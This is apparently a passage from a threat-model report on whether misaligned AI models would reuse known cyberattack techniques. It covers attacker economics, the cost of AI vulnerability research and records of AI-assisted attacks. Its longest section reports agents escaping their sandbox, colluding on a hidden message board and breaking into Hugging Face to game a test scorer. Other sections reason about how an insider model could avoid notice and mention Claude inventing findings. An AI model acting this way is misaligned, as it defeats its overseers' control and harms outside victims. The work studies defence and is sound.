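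The worm's most plausibly new technique was the way it sabotaged the centrifuges. It altered their controllers so that they spun at damaging speeds while the plant's operators saw normal readings. No publicly known attack had sabotaged industrial machinery in this way. A defender with a complete list of earlier attacks could have recognised how the worm spread, but the list would not have included this kind of sabotage.

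The SolarWinds attack was less original than its reputation suggests, because attacking victims through a supplier was already a documented technique. Russian state hackers hid malicious code in an update to a widely used network management program, and thousands of organisations installed it. The attack came to light in December 2020. Di Tizio's dataset, which ends eleven months before that, includes five campaigns that attacked victims through a supplier.

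The procedure was new, and to some extent the orchestration was too. The hackers turned one break-in into possible access to thousands of networks, then chose a small number of them to explore further. The altered update was in use for months before anyone noticed. An experienced analyst could have named the general technique throughout that time, but this made little difference because the update looked normal to the organisations that installed it.

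Few operations are on this scale, and recent innovations have usually been more modest. In 2025 Google saw dozens of groups adopt a trick called ClickFix, in which attackers show people a fake error message or identity check and persuade them to run a harmful command themselves. This is a new version of an old technique, tricking users into running malicious code. In 28% of Rahman's reports, attackers did this with a malicious file. The spread of ClickFix also shows that a procedure that works doesn't stay new for long, because other attackers can copy it.

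In 2025, attackers used a previously unknown flaw in Oracle's business software to carry out a familiar kind of operation. They began exploiting the flaw by August, weeks before a fix was available, and stole documents from companies that used the software. In late September, they sent extortion emails to executives. Mandiant attributes the campaign to a suspected branch of FIN11, a criminal group that Charrier and colleagues link to zero-days in four of the previous five years. It based the attribution partly on the sequence of events. FIN11 had repeatedly exploited a zero-day in popular business software and begun large-scale extortion some weeks later, so investigators could recognise the group's pattern even though the flaw was new.

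## Why human attackers reuse techniques, and whether a model would have the same reasons

Human attackers repeat techniques mostly because the old ones still work, according to the reuse view, or mostly because new ones take too much effort to develop, according to the departure view. The best-developed theory of reuse combines both explanations. That theory is about software flaws, so it applies directly to new flaws and targets but only loosely to new techniques.

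### The work-averse attacker

*The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) reports that, of about 50,000 vulnerabilities in public databases, attackers on the web were using roughly 100. Security standards, by contrast, assume that somebody will eventually exploit every severe vulnerability, so they advise organisations to fix them all.

Allodi and colleagues argue that attackers reuse exploits to avoid unnecessary work. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015) presents an early version of this explanation. Writing a reliable exploit takes time and expertise, and the attacker must do that work before earning anything. Keeping a finished exploit in use takes little work, because software can disguise it again within minutes. Its returns fall as people install updates, but slowly. Allodi and colleagues cite research showing that it can take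 more than six months for 90% of vulnerable systems to get the fix. An attacker therefore does best to keep using the old exploit until its returns have fallen enough to justify the work of developing a new one.

The theory describes *mass attackers*, who target large numbers of computers and care little which ones they compromise. Most buy or rent exploits from a common pool rather than write their own, so the theory treats all attackers with similar aims as if they jointly decided when to switch to a new exploit.

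### The formula

Allodi and colleagues calculate the best time to adopt a new exploit as follows, where log is the natural logarithm:

T★ = (1/δ) × log[ C(v∣V)/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × (θ(V∪{v}) − θ(V)) × N ]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| T★ | How long the attacker waits before adopting the new exploit | To be calculated |
| V | The vulnerabilities the attacker already exploits | – |
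| v | The new vulnerability | – |
| C(v∣V) | The fixed cost of developing an exploit for v, given those for V | Varies |
| r | Average revenue from one compromised machine | $1 a day |
| N | Number of target machines | 1,000 |
| θ(V) | Share of the machines that the old exploits can reach | 50% |
| θ(V∪{v}) | Share that the old and new exploits can reach together | 60% |
| λ | Rate at which updates and security products protect machines | 1% a day |
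| δ | Discount rate: how much less the attacker values later income | 1% a day |

The formula holds only if C(v∣V)/(rN) is at least 1/N + (δ/(λ + δ)) × (θ(V∪{v}) − θ(V)). This keeps the number inside the logarithm at 1 or more, so the wait is never negative. The formula also assumes that the attacker is indifferent to risk, thinks only about the next exploit, and pays almost nothing to maintain the old ones. The attacker stops waiting and adopts the new exploit once the gain from further delay has dropped to what a single machine earns.

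In the example, the new exploit adds 100 machines and δ/(λ + δ) is one half, so the second term inside the brackets is 50. The wait in days is then 100 × log(C − 50).

| Cost of the new exploit | Number inside the logarithm | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 9,950 | 921 days |
| $1,000 | 950 | 686 days |
| $100 | 50 | 391 days |
| $51 | 1 | None |

These waits show the direction of the effect but are useless as forecasts, because the values are invented and a discount rate of 1% a day is very steep. The proof in the working paper *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, by Allodi, Massacci and Williams, also seems to contain a slip, because it multiplies the cost by δ in one line but not in the next. With that factor restored, the four waits in the example would correspond to costs 100 times as high, from $1 million down to $5,100.

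After the correction, a cheaper exploit still means a shorter wait. If a new exploit costs less than the discounted income from the machines it adds ($5,000 in the example), any delay loses money and the attacker should adopt it at once.

Allodi and colleagues also consider the all-powerful attacker that security standards assume, for whom the cost of a new exploit approaches zero. They conclude that this attacker could adopt new exploits at any time, even ones with little effect. That case lies outside the formula's own condition, but the reasoning is easy to follow, since cost no longer holds the attacker back. However, if a free new exploit reaches no new machines, the attacker earns nothing extra from it and has no reason to prefer it to the old one.

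### The test on Symantec's records

Allodi and colleagues tested the theory on two million attack signatures, which Symantec's security products recorded when they detected attacks on more than a million computers. The records covered up to three years for each computer. The researchers matched each signature to the vulnerability under attack and dropped the 112 signature types, out of 1,573, that could refer to more than one vulnerability. They could not see when attackers adopted an exploit, so they paired successive attacks on similar computers and measured the time between them.

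If attackers avoid work, the second attack in a pair should usually use the same vulnerability as the first. Less often, it should use a vulnerability in a different version of the same software, which gives access to new machines. It should almost never use a second vulnerability in the same version, because the first exploit already works on machines running that version.

Repeat attacks on the same vulnerability were the most common kind of pair in every category of software. The other two kinds followed the predicted order for plug-ins. Productivity software had neither kind, which fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. For servers, the two kinds were almost equally common, and their order was sometimes reversed, possibly by chance. Allodi and colleagues had expected a small difference for servers because company servers have better defences than home computers, and an attacker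 may need several exploits for one version to get past them.

The results for Internet Explorer were the reverse of the predicted order, but only because of one pair of flaws in version 7 of the browser. The published exploit for one flaw was little more than the exploit for the other, rearranged and with the variables renamed. The second exploit had taken almost no work to write, and attackers used it although it reached no new machines. One pair, explained after the fact, is weak evidence, but it is the closest example in the data to a new exploit that takes no work to write.

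Attackers were also slow to switch to new vulnerabilities. It took about 800 days for a computer to become as likely to face an attack on a new vulnerability as on the old one. Among pairs of attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit.

The evidence is better for the general pattern than for the theory behind it. The coefficients in the researchers' regressions had the predicted signs after controlling for user type, but the regressions explained only about 10% of the variation in how many machines were attacked. The data are also old (July 2013) and cover only Windows computers.

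Allodi and colleagues mention two other explanations for the slow turnover. Only a handful of people may be able to write good exploits, or attackers may struggle to find suppliers for all the parts of an attack. The researchers doubt the first, because several sellers compete in the underground markets. Which explanation is right matters less for predicting a model's behaviour, because AI could reduce the cause of the delay in all three. A capable model would need neither a rare specialist nor a supplier.

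### What it costs AI systems to find vulnerabilities

The price of finding a flaw has fallen quickly. *The falling cost of a hack*, by the security company Xint, describes a test of seven publicly available models on a critical flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The flaw was not in the models' training data. An older model ran for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding it. A newer one found it for $43 in July 2026, and in September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, and the test covered only one flaw, which the testers already knew about.

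Other results from 2026 were also cheap to produce. The system in *Revelio* (2026) found 19 previously unknown flaws in widely used software for about $300, or $16 each. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports an average cost of just over eight cents per working exploit for common kinds of flaw in packages for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs.

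Harder targets cost more. Claude Mythos Preview found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD in a run that cost under $50, but the whole search cost about $20,000, according to VentureBeat. The larger figure is the better guide to what an attacker would pay, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

Turning a flaw into a working exploit is a separate task from finding it, and for a person it is often the larger one. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Anthropic turned a known flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, into an exploit giving full control in under a day and for less than $2,000. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 181 of 250 attempts, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 produced two. Each attempt began with a crash that somebody had already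 found, and Anthropic had removed the browser's sandbox and other protections, so an exploit for the full browser would have taken more work.

Newer models are not always cheaper to run. In *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of how well agents find flaws in phone apps, the average cost per attempt for six apps ranged from about $7 to $66, whether or not the agent found anything. Claude Opus 5 cost less than Opus 4.8 on four of the apps and more on the other two.

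These prices also leave out most of the human work. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes a team's experience using agents to find flaws in operating systems, drivers and web applications. The agents did best when they followed a structured, multi-step process that people had designed, and worse when simply told to find flaws. Even so, models can save a lot of time. Epoch AI, a research institute, cites the security company Palo Alto Networks' statement that the latest models did the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks, though Epoch adds that earlier models might have found some of the same flaws.

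### What cheaper research would change

If the cost of a new exploit has fallen from tens of thousands of dollars to hundreds, the theory predicts that attackers will replace their exploits much sooner and choose from a wider range of targets. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2025) uses a simpler formula, in which an attack is worth the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the fixed cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not 1,000 times cheaper, so criminals have concentrated on popular software. If the fixed cost falls far enough, obscure programs become worth attacking too.

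Carlini and colleagues give a similar explanation for why ransomware attacks are so alike. Criminals encrypt everybody's files and demand payment because working out what each victim would pay most to protect takes too much human effort. They write that this is "not due to lack of imagination". In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) likewise expect agents to tailor their actions to each victim and to change approach when they meet a defence.

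Both papers support part of the departure view, since they suggest that human attackers reuse techniques partly because they have to. But the changes they describe are mostly new targets and new procedures. A blackmailer who reads a victim's email to choose the most damaging secret is still stealing data and demanding money. None of the studies of cost estimate the cost of devising a new general technique, which is probably much harder than finding one more flaw of a familiar type.

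AI also makes known flaws easier to exploit. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Markovic (2026), reporting on Google's figures in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, writes that the number of vulnerabilities published each month doubled in 2026, and that half of those found by AI let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей* ("AI is changing the search for vulnerabilities"), adds that the time between the release of a fix and a working exploit keeps getting shorter. An attacker with a capable model therefore has a growing stock of published flaws and can exploit them sooner. Whether the attacker turns to undiscovered flaws depends on which kind takes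 less work for a given target, and that may often still be the published kind.

Attackers have so far exploited only 1% of the flaws that AI has found, according to research by VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation, reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). One VulnCheck researcher said that AI was, for now, helping vulnerability research more than exploitation. The figure probably understates attackers' use of AI, because criminals who use a model to find a flaw have no reason to say so. Still, it suggests that a large supply of new flaws doesn't by itself make attackers abandon the old ones.

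### An insider with one target

A misaligned model inside a company would differ from a mass attacker in almost every way that matters to the theory. It would have one target instead of thousands, and it might not want money. In their working paper, Allodi and colleagues say it is unclear whether their approach could cover even human attackers who choose a particular victim. Carlini and colleagues limit their argument to criminals seeking profit.

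The long waits in Symantec's data come from a slow decline in returns, which a model with a single target would not face. If a documented technique already achieves the model's aim, a new one adds nothing, however easy it is to develop. If no documented technique works, a new one is worth as much as the aim itself. The model's choice would then depend less on how much effort the research takes than on how well the company had closed the known routes. This reasoning favours the reuse view in a loosely run network, where the model's own account can reach most of the data, and the departure view in a tightly restricted one, provided the model can find something new.

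Unlike a human attacker, a misaligned model would be spending its operator's computing power, so the main deterrent would be the risk that somebody noticed. A search costing $20,000 would probably attract questions, but one costing $4 might not stand out from a day's ordinary work. Falling prices could therefore matter to an insider too, because they make research less conspicuous.

### Reasons other than cost

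Anyone has good reason to reuse a technique that works reliably, and this reason would probably matter more to a misaligned model than to a criminal. Criminals who attack many targets can tolerate some failures. Carlini and colleagues note that if 10% of attempts fail because the attacker's model reported a flaw that didn't exist, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. A misaligned model inside one company might get only one attempt before its operators investigated, and could then lose its access or be retrained. A method that had worked many times for other attackers would be safer for it than one it had just devised. This assumes that the model cares about being caught and can judge its chances, which may not be true of every misaligned model.

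Shared tools explain much of the resemblance between human attackers, since people who rent the same exploits leave similar traces. A model that can write its own software depends less on shared tools, but it might still use them because running an existing tool can be much cheaper than reasoning through the task. When Carlini and colleagues searched half a million emails from the energy company Enron for passwords and other secrets, a standard commercial scanner cost $1.50. The cheapest suitable language models cost $60 to $100, although one of them found about twice as many passwords as the scanner. Prices have changed since 2025, but a model with a limited budget would have a similar reason to run an ordinary program where one was good enough. The easiest programs for it to reach would be the company's own, which may differ from the ones criminals share.

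Human attackers also reuse techniques out of habit, and whether a model would do the same is harder to judge. Human teams learn certain tools, write down what worked and teach it to new members, which is partly why investigators can recognise a group such as FIN11 from one campaign to the next. A model doesn't form habits over a career, but its training could leave it with strong preferences among methods that work equally well. Every copy of the model would share those preferences, so attacks by separate copies might resemble each other more than attacks by separate human teams do.

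Of the reasons human attackers reuse techniques, blending in with ordinary work applies best to a model. Human intruders like to use valid accounts and software that is already installed, because this attracts less attention than bringing in something unusual. Zhuo and colleagues expect AI agents to do the same, working within a system's normal functions as a logged-in user would. A model that a company has installed starts with an account and a job that involves using it. This motive remains even if new techniques become easier to develop, because an unfamiliar method could draw attention that a routine action would not.

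Allodi and colleagues assume that old exploits take almost no effort to maintain, and they say that the theory would need revision if defenders could widely detect every variant of an attack. A company that reliably caught documented techniques would create that situation for a model inside it. Each use of an old technique would then risk discovery, so the model, unlike most human attackers so far, would have a reason to look for new ones.

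## What human attackers do with AI models

Attackers with a capable model can already do research that used to take too much effort. Their behaviour is therefore an early test of whether making research easier leads to new techniques. So far, most have asked models for help with things attackers were already doing. The clearest change is that a model now carries out most of the tasks in some operations.

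### What attackers ask for

Guru and colleagues' June 2026 study of 832 banned accounts is the most detailed record of this activity. Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. All 13,873 observations fitted ATT&CK, and they covered 482 techniques and sub-techniques, close to the 452 in Rahman's reports on earlier attacks, although ATT&CK had grown in between. The median account had 16 techniques, compared with 13 in Rahman's median report, but one account can cover several projects.

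Most of the activity was preparation. About 67% of the accounts used Claude to develop malware, and 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Four late-stage goals (moving through a network, gaining higher privileges, sending out stolen data and causing damage) made up 8.7% of the observations. This limits what we can learn from the study about a misaligned model, which would already be inside the network and start at the stage where these attackers used Claude least.

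A technique listed in ATT&CK can still be rare in practice. Verizon's analysts tried to measure this in the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, using Anthropic's data on 793 accounts from the first 11 months of the same period. For each technique, they counted the malicious programs and hacking tools that MITRE lists as using it. The median observation involved a technique with 55 such programs. Less than 2.5% of observations involved a technique with one or none, such as a way of tampering with the firmware that starts a computer.

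The median is better evidence of reuse than the perfect fit to ATT&CK, because it could easily have come out differently. It would have been much lower if attackers had mostly used Claude to attempt obscure methods. However, Verizon's analysts point out that their measure only ranks techniques already in ATT&CK, so it can't detect a new one. It also counts software, so a technique that needs no special program could look rare even if attackers use it often. A comparable figure for attackers working without AI would help show whether models make people more or less adventurous.

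Verizon's analysts found that phishing made up 44% of AI-assisted techniques for getting into networks, and exploiting software flaws made up 32%. But phishing started about 16% of breaches, the same share as a year earlier, which suggests that AI was not making phishing against companies much more successful. Exploitation became more common, though the data cannot show how much of that was due to AI.

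### Higher risk scores, similar techniques

Over the year, the accounts' risk ratings changed much more than their techniques did.

| Measure | Change from the first six months to the second |
|---|---|
| Accounts rated medium risk or higher | From 33.5% to 56.1% |
| Median number of techniques per account | 16 in both periods |
| Looking up accounts inside a network | Up 8.9% |
| Sending out stolen data automatically | Up 6.2% |
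| Developing malware and other tools | Down 12% |
| Phishing | Down 8.6% |

Guru and colleagues see this as a shift from preparing attacks to carrying them out, including by people with little skill. The shift was modest and took place among documented techniques, and the most common techniques stayed much the same.

Anthropic devised the risk score, which gives an account up to 35 points for the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could contribute to the harm, and up to 30 for the actual or potential consequences. Traditional risk formulas multiply such parts, which would give zero to somebody who had built working malware but had no known victim. Guru and colleagues wanted such cases to stand out, so they add the parts instead. The score therefore measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

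Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise in ratings. The rise was also nearly all from low to medium, since Anthropic rated less than 1% of the accounts in Verizon's data as high or critical. If many accounts scored close to the boundary between low and medium, a small increase in scores could have moved many of them to medium.

The number of techniques an account used only weakly predicted its score, with a correlation of 0.27, which explains about 7% of the variation. Anthropic reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Claude graded the attackers' skill, but leaving those grades out of the score did not change the order of the top six accounts. The best predictor was whether an attacker used Claude to move through a victim's network. Accounts that did so scored 10.5 points higher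 on average, although this activity too has long been documented.

### The espionage campaign

Anthropic gave the maximum score of 100 to the espionage campaign it detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The attackers used 30 techniques, covering 13 of ATT&CK's 14 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had a similar range.

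Guru and colleagues attribute the high score to the AI agent's role. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as when to start exploiting a flaw and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving approval.

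The attackers' software mainly connected Claude to existing open-source tools, and Anthropic describes its focus as "integration rather than novel capabilities". The attackers also told Claude it was helping a security company with defensive testing. A model that accepted this role would probably work as a security tester does, so both the role and the tools may explain some of the resemblance to earlier attacks.

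Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. A misaligned model working alone would have no one to check its work, though later models may need less checking.

The maximum score is fairly weak evidence that orchestration made the campaign dangerous. A campaign can only reach 100 with full marks in all three parts, so the score also reflects who the attackers were and whom they broke into. The scoring also favours orchestration, because it gives more points for tools that can automate actions than for a chat window. The division of labour is better evidence, since Claude worked for hours at a time on tasks that would otherwise have required skilled people. Anthropic detected the campaign through activity on its own service, so it is unclear whether the victims' detection rules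 would have caught it.

### New flaws and rebuilt tools

More attackers have since adopted this way of working. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. The attackers ranged from state groups to lone individuals. Free software now provides much of the scaffolding that the espionage group had to build. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't be used to estimate how common such operations are.

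One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, had agents check whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, the agents rebuilt the malware until it went undetected, then prepared it for reuse. The technique is old, as it was with the malware that rewrote its own code every hour, but here the agents ran the whole cycle of testing and rebuilding with little human help.

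Other operators used Claude to look for new flaws. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes an operation run partly by undergraduates at a Chinese university. The operators had Claude research vulnerabilities around the clock, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in one month. Turning a possible flaw into a successful attack takes much more work. The case still fits the prediction that attackers will find more new flaws as research becomes easier, though it is not an example of a new general technique.

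### Agents that resemble each other

Investigators often identify a group by its habitual techniques, as they did with FIN11. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI undermines this method because agents running on the same model behave alike and can also imitate known groups. In the paper's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 played five state-backed groups from Russia, China and North Korea, with instructions based on each group's ATT&CK page. Each version attacked two simulated networks, one modelled on a company and one on a military exercise, and faced each of two AI defenders once per network, for 20 runs in all.

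The agents started in much the same way whichever group they were playing, by scanning the network, looking for services and guessing passwords. Balassone and colleagues write that all 20 runs used these three techniques, though their list for one run leaves out scanning. Differences between the groups appeared only when an agent got further into a network. On the company network, where every run at least partly succeeded, 55% to 80% of the techniques used matched the profile of the group the agent was playing. Balassone and colleagues conclude that individuals could now pass for state-backed groups.

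That conclusion is probably too strong. The agents had instructions to imitate these groups, and well-documented groups share many techniques, so a fairly high match is not surprising. The agents also wrote no custom malware and did not try to remove traces of their activity, although some of the real groups are known for such precautions. Investigators usually have more evidence than a list of techniques.

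The experiments are more useful as evidence of the model's own tendencies. In eight of the ten runs on the company network, the agent took over the defenders' monitoring software and used it to control other computers. None of the group profiles included this. Balassone and colleagues call the behaviour undocumented, but in their own records they classify it under existing ATT&CK techniques for misusing administrative software, so it was at most a new procedure for using known techniques. The takeover was also easy because the software still had its default passwords.

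Still, separate copies of one model repeatedly made the same choice without being told to, as they would if training had given them shared preferences. The copies also shared tools and scaffolding, which could explain some of the similarity. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which developed the scaffolding, and they acknowledge testing only one attacking model.

The simulated military network had far fewer easy routes. The agents mostly fell back on repeated scanning and password guessing, with more than 80,000 guesses in one run, and made almost no progress. This is close to the situation where the reuse and departure views differ, and the agents' behavior fit the reuse view. However, the agents were instructed to act like documented groups, which may have discouraged invention, and more capable models have appeared since.

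If agents resemble each other, investigators may find it harder to tell who is behind an attack, but defenders could notice attacks more easily because a single rule might catch many attackers. Scanning and password guessing most often alerted the defenders in these tests. But even predictable agents can go undetected, since the defender never noticed the attacker in three of the ten runs on the company network.

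### How much each view gains

Anthropic's records probably over-represent familiar attacks, because automated safeguards detect those more easily. An attacker with an original idea might also avoid Anthropic's service and run a model privately. People also set the aims of these attacks, so the records could look much the same whether a misaligned model would reuse techniques or invent them.

For these reasons, the evidence supports the reuse view only slightly and weakens the departure view about as little. The best support for the reuse view is Verizon's finding about familiar techniques, which suggests that access to a model has not yet led many people to try unusual ones. Supporters of the departure view can point to the new flaws and rebuilt malware, and they can fairly add that none of the cyber operations in Anthropic's September report used the company's most capable models, Fable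 and Mythos.

These cases support the orchestration view most, though only moderately. It predicts that models will use known techniques to run longer and wider operations, which describes the espionage campaign and several later cases well. But these are a small number of hand-picked operations, and people chose the targets in all of them. The view also predicts that orchestration will often defeat detection, and these cases offer little evidence for or against that.

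## What AI agents have done when they attacked unauthorised targets

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, without being told to. The agents chose the target and most of the methods themselves, whereas people chose the targets in the attacks that Anthropic recorded, so this incident is much closer to the case of a misaligned model. The agents mostly used familiar techniques, but some of the flaws they exploited were new. The way they organised themselves has little precedent among human attackers.

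### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to write a working exploit for a particular flaw in a program. The agent proves that the exploit works by retrieving a secret piece of text called a flag. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model, which it had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model running with reduced safeguards.

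Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. The agent could install software only through an internal store, which ran on a commercial program called Artifactory. From 8 July, agents exploited an unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. They then took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone, and used it as a base.

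On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that had been publicly exposed. Early the next morning, the same agent uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose private files. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on a server. In under 13 hours, agents went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator access across several groups of servers. They also downloaded private source code.

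Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to its timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The agents took 7,677 of those actions on 11 July, according to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym and a similar test.

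Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI-assisted detection first flagged the break-in. The company shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later, without knowing who was responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents might be responsible.

### What the agents wanted

The main outside investigation is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

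The trouble began with tasks the agents could not solve. OpenAI's version of the test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from this group. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had got by cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked.

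Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as seeking access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and the solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap. Hugging Face, which had no access to the agents' reasoning, had inferred that they came to steal the solutions.

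The agents attacked another company to get around a scorer that they believed read transcripts. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had already calculated. A misaligned model's choice of method may likewise depend on what it believes defenders are checking, and that belief could be false.

These agents count as misaligned because they pursued an aim that OpenAI had not intended and would have rejected. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One declined to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it considered this social engineering. But ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One, for example, wrote "task impossible, peers doing it" and carried on.

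### Familiar techniques and new flaws

Inside Hugging Face, the intrusion followed a conventional course. The agents explored the network, set up a way to send commands from outside, collected credentials, gained higher privileges and moved from one system to another. The timeline calls this a "standard escalation shape". *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) describes a "classic attack pattern", and the security company Elastic (2026) says its existing detection rules cover these types of behaviour. OpenAI writes that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", though it expects them to make attackers much more capable.

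These are judgements about the attack as a whole, and an attack that is familiar overall could include an unfamiliar step. They are still fairly credible, especially Hugging Face's. A company that has just been hacked has a reason to call the attacker's methods extraordinary, but Hugging Face concluded that a human could have found and used the same exploits.

The flaws that the agents exploited were the most novel part of the break-in. OpenAI describes several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory that agents exploited between June and July. One gave them administrator rights, others let them reach the internet or replace stored software, and another let them run their own code. Willison counted eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI staff in the release notes for the patched version, though some may have come from later checks. The agents also found flaws in the part of Hugging Face's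 system that processes datasets.

Most of these flaws were familiar types. Some let an agent trick a server into fetching material for it, and one came from a failure to reject a forged credential. In this respect, the agents resembled the skilled human attackers in Google's records, who also found new examples of known kinds of mistake.

Some of the procedures were also new. In one case, agents extracted information indirectly through several public web services, which OpenAI calls a "creative use of combinations of publicly available tools". They also passed commands to Hugging Face's servers through a dataset hosted on Hugging Face. Attackers have long hidden their commands in ordinary web services, so this was a new procedure for a documented technique.

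The agents used existing material when it was easier than devising something new. They got into Hugging Face partly with leaked credentials. On 19 July, after that attack had ended, agents working on OpenAI's own servers needed higher privileges, so they downloaded a published exploit for a recent Linux flaw and adapted it to their machine. The same day, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to Artifactory. OpenAI's agents had already found zero-days, so they probably used published and leftover material because it was convenient.

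The sandbox escape comes closest to testing the reuse view against the departure view, because OpenAI had closed the obvious routes. The agents looked for new flaws that would let them use familiar techniques, and none of the accounts describes them devising a new general method. This fits the reuse view better, but the agents found a usable flaw, so they never had to manage without one. The networks they encountered after the escape had exposed credentials and ordinary weaknesses, which gave them little reason to invent anything.

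### How the agents organised themselves

The main message board began with one agent that had decided its task was impossible. It noticed that it could leave short notes in Artifactory for other agents to read, and used them to ask for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

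About ten hours after the board started, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder handed over its notes, and the new agent began assigning work to others. While active, it issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced to it.

The agents developed rules for working together. They named owners for shared resources and used standard words to pause or veto an action. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. The rules did not always work. For example, one agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

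When an agent showed that Hugging Face's server would disclose files, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined the attack. Over 90% of the agents active on the board at that stage took part. Many specialised in one part of the intrusion, and several acted as coordinators.

Human attackers also divide their work. Ransomware groups rent software to partners, and criminals who have never met trade stolen passwords on forums. But they expect to be paid, and they take time to build trust. These agents shared exploits freely within minutes, often with no benefit to their own tasks. Some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail so that others could learn from the results. The agents recruiting for these experiments looked for others that had nearly used up their budgets, and pressured the reluctant ones. Human groups do nothing quite like this, partly because people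 still have a future to protect when they run out of time on one job.

OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. The behaviour was less new to the research model, which went through part of its training after agents began leaving each other notes in Artifactory during training in May. OpenAI thinks agents learned to improvise such channels because it had trained them to collaborate through an official tool. It wiped the old board on 6 July, when it replaced Artifactory with a fresh copy. Agents had built another by 8 July, and an agent unaware of that one started the main board a few hours later.

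Separate agents came up with the same idea in other cases too. Two of them invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, and the second apparently did not know about the first. This supports the suggestion that copies of one model share preferences and will tend to make similar choices. A defender who has seen one copy's methods may therefore be able to roughly predict what the next one will try.

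It is less clear how much the agents' organisation contributed to the break-in. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability could not have, however long it worked. But their examples come mostly from the agents' research into cheating. In the attack on Hugging Face, individual agents made the main breakthroughs, and the others learned of them through the board. One capable agent might have got far alone, though more slowly and over fewer systems.

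### How the agents differed from a human intruder

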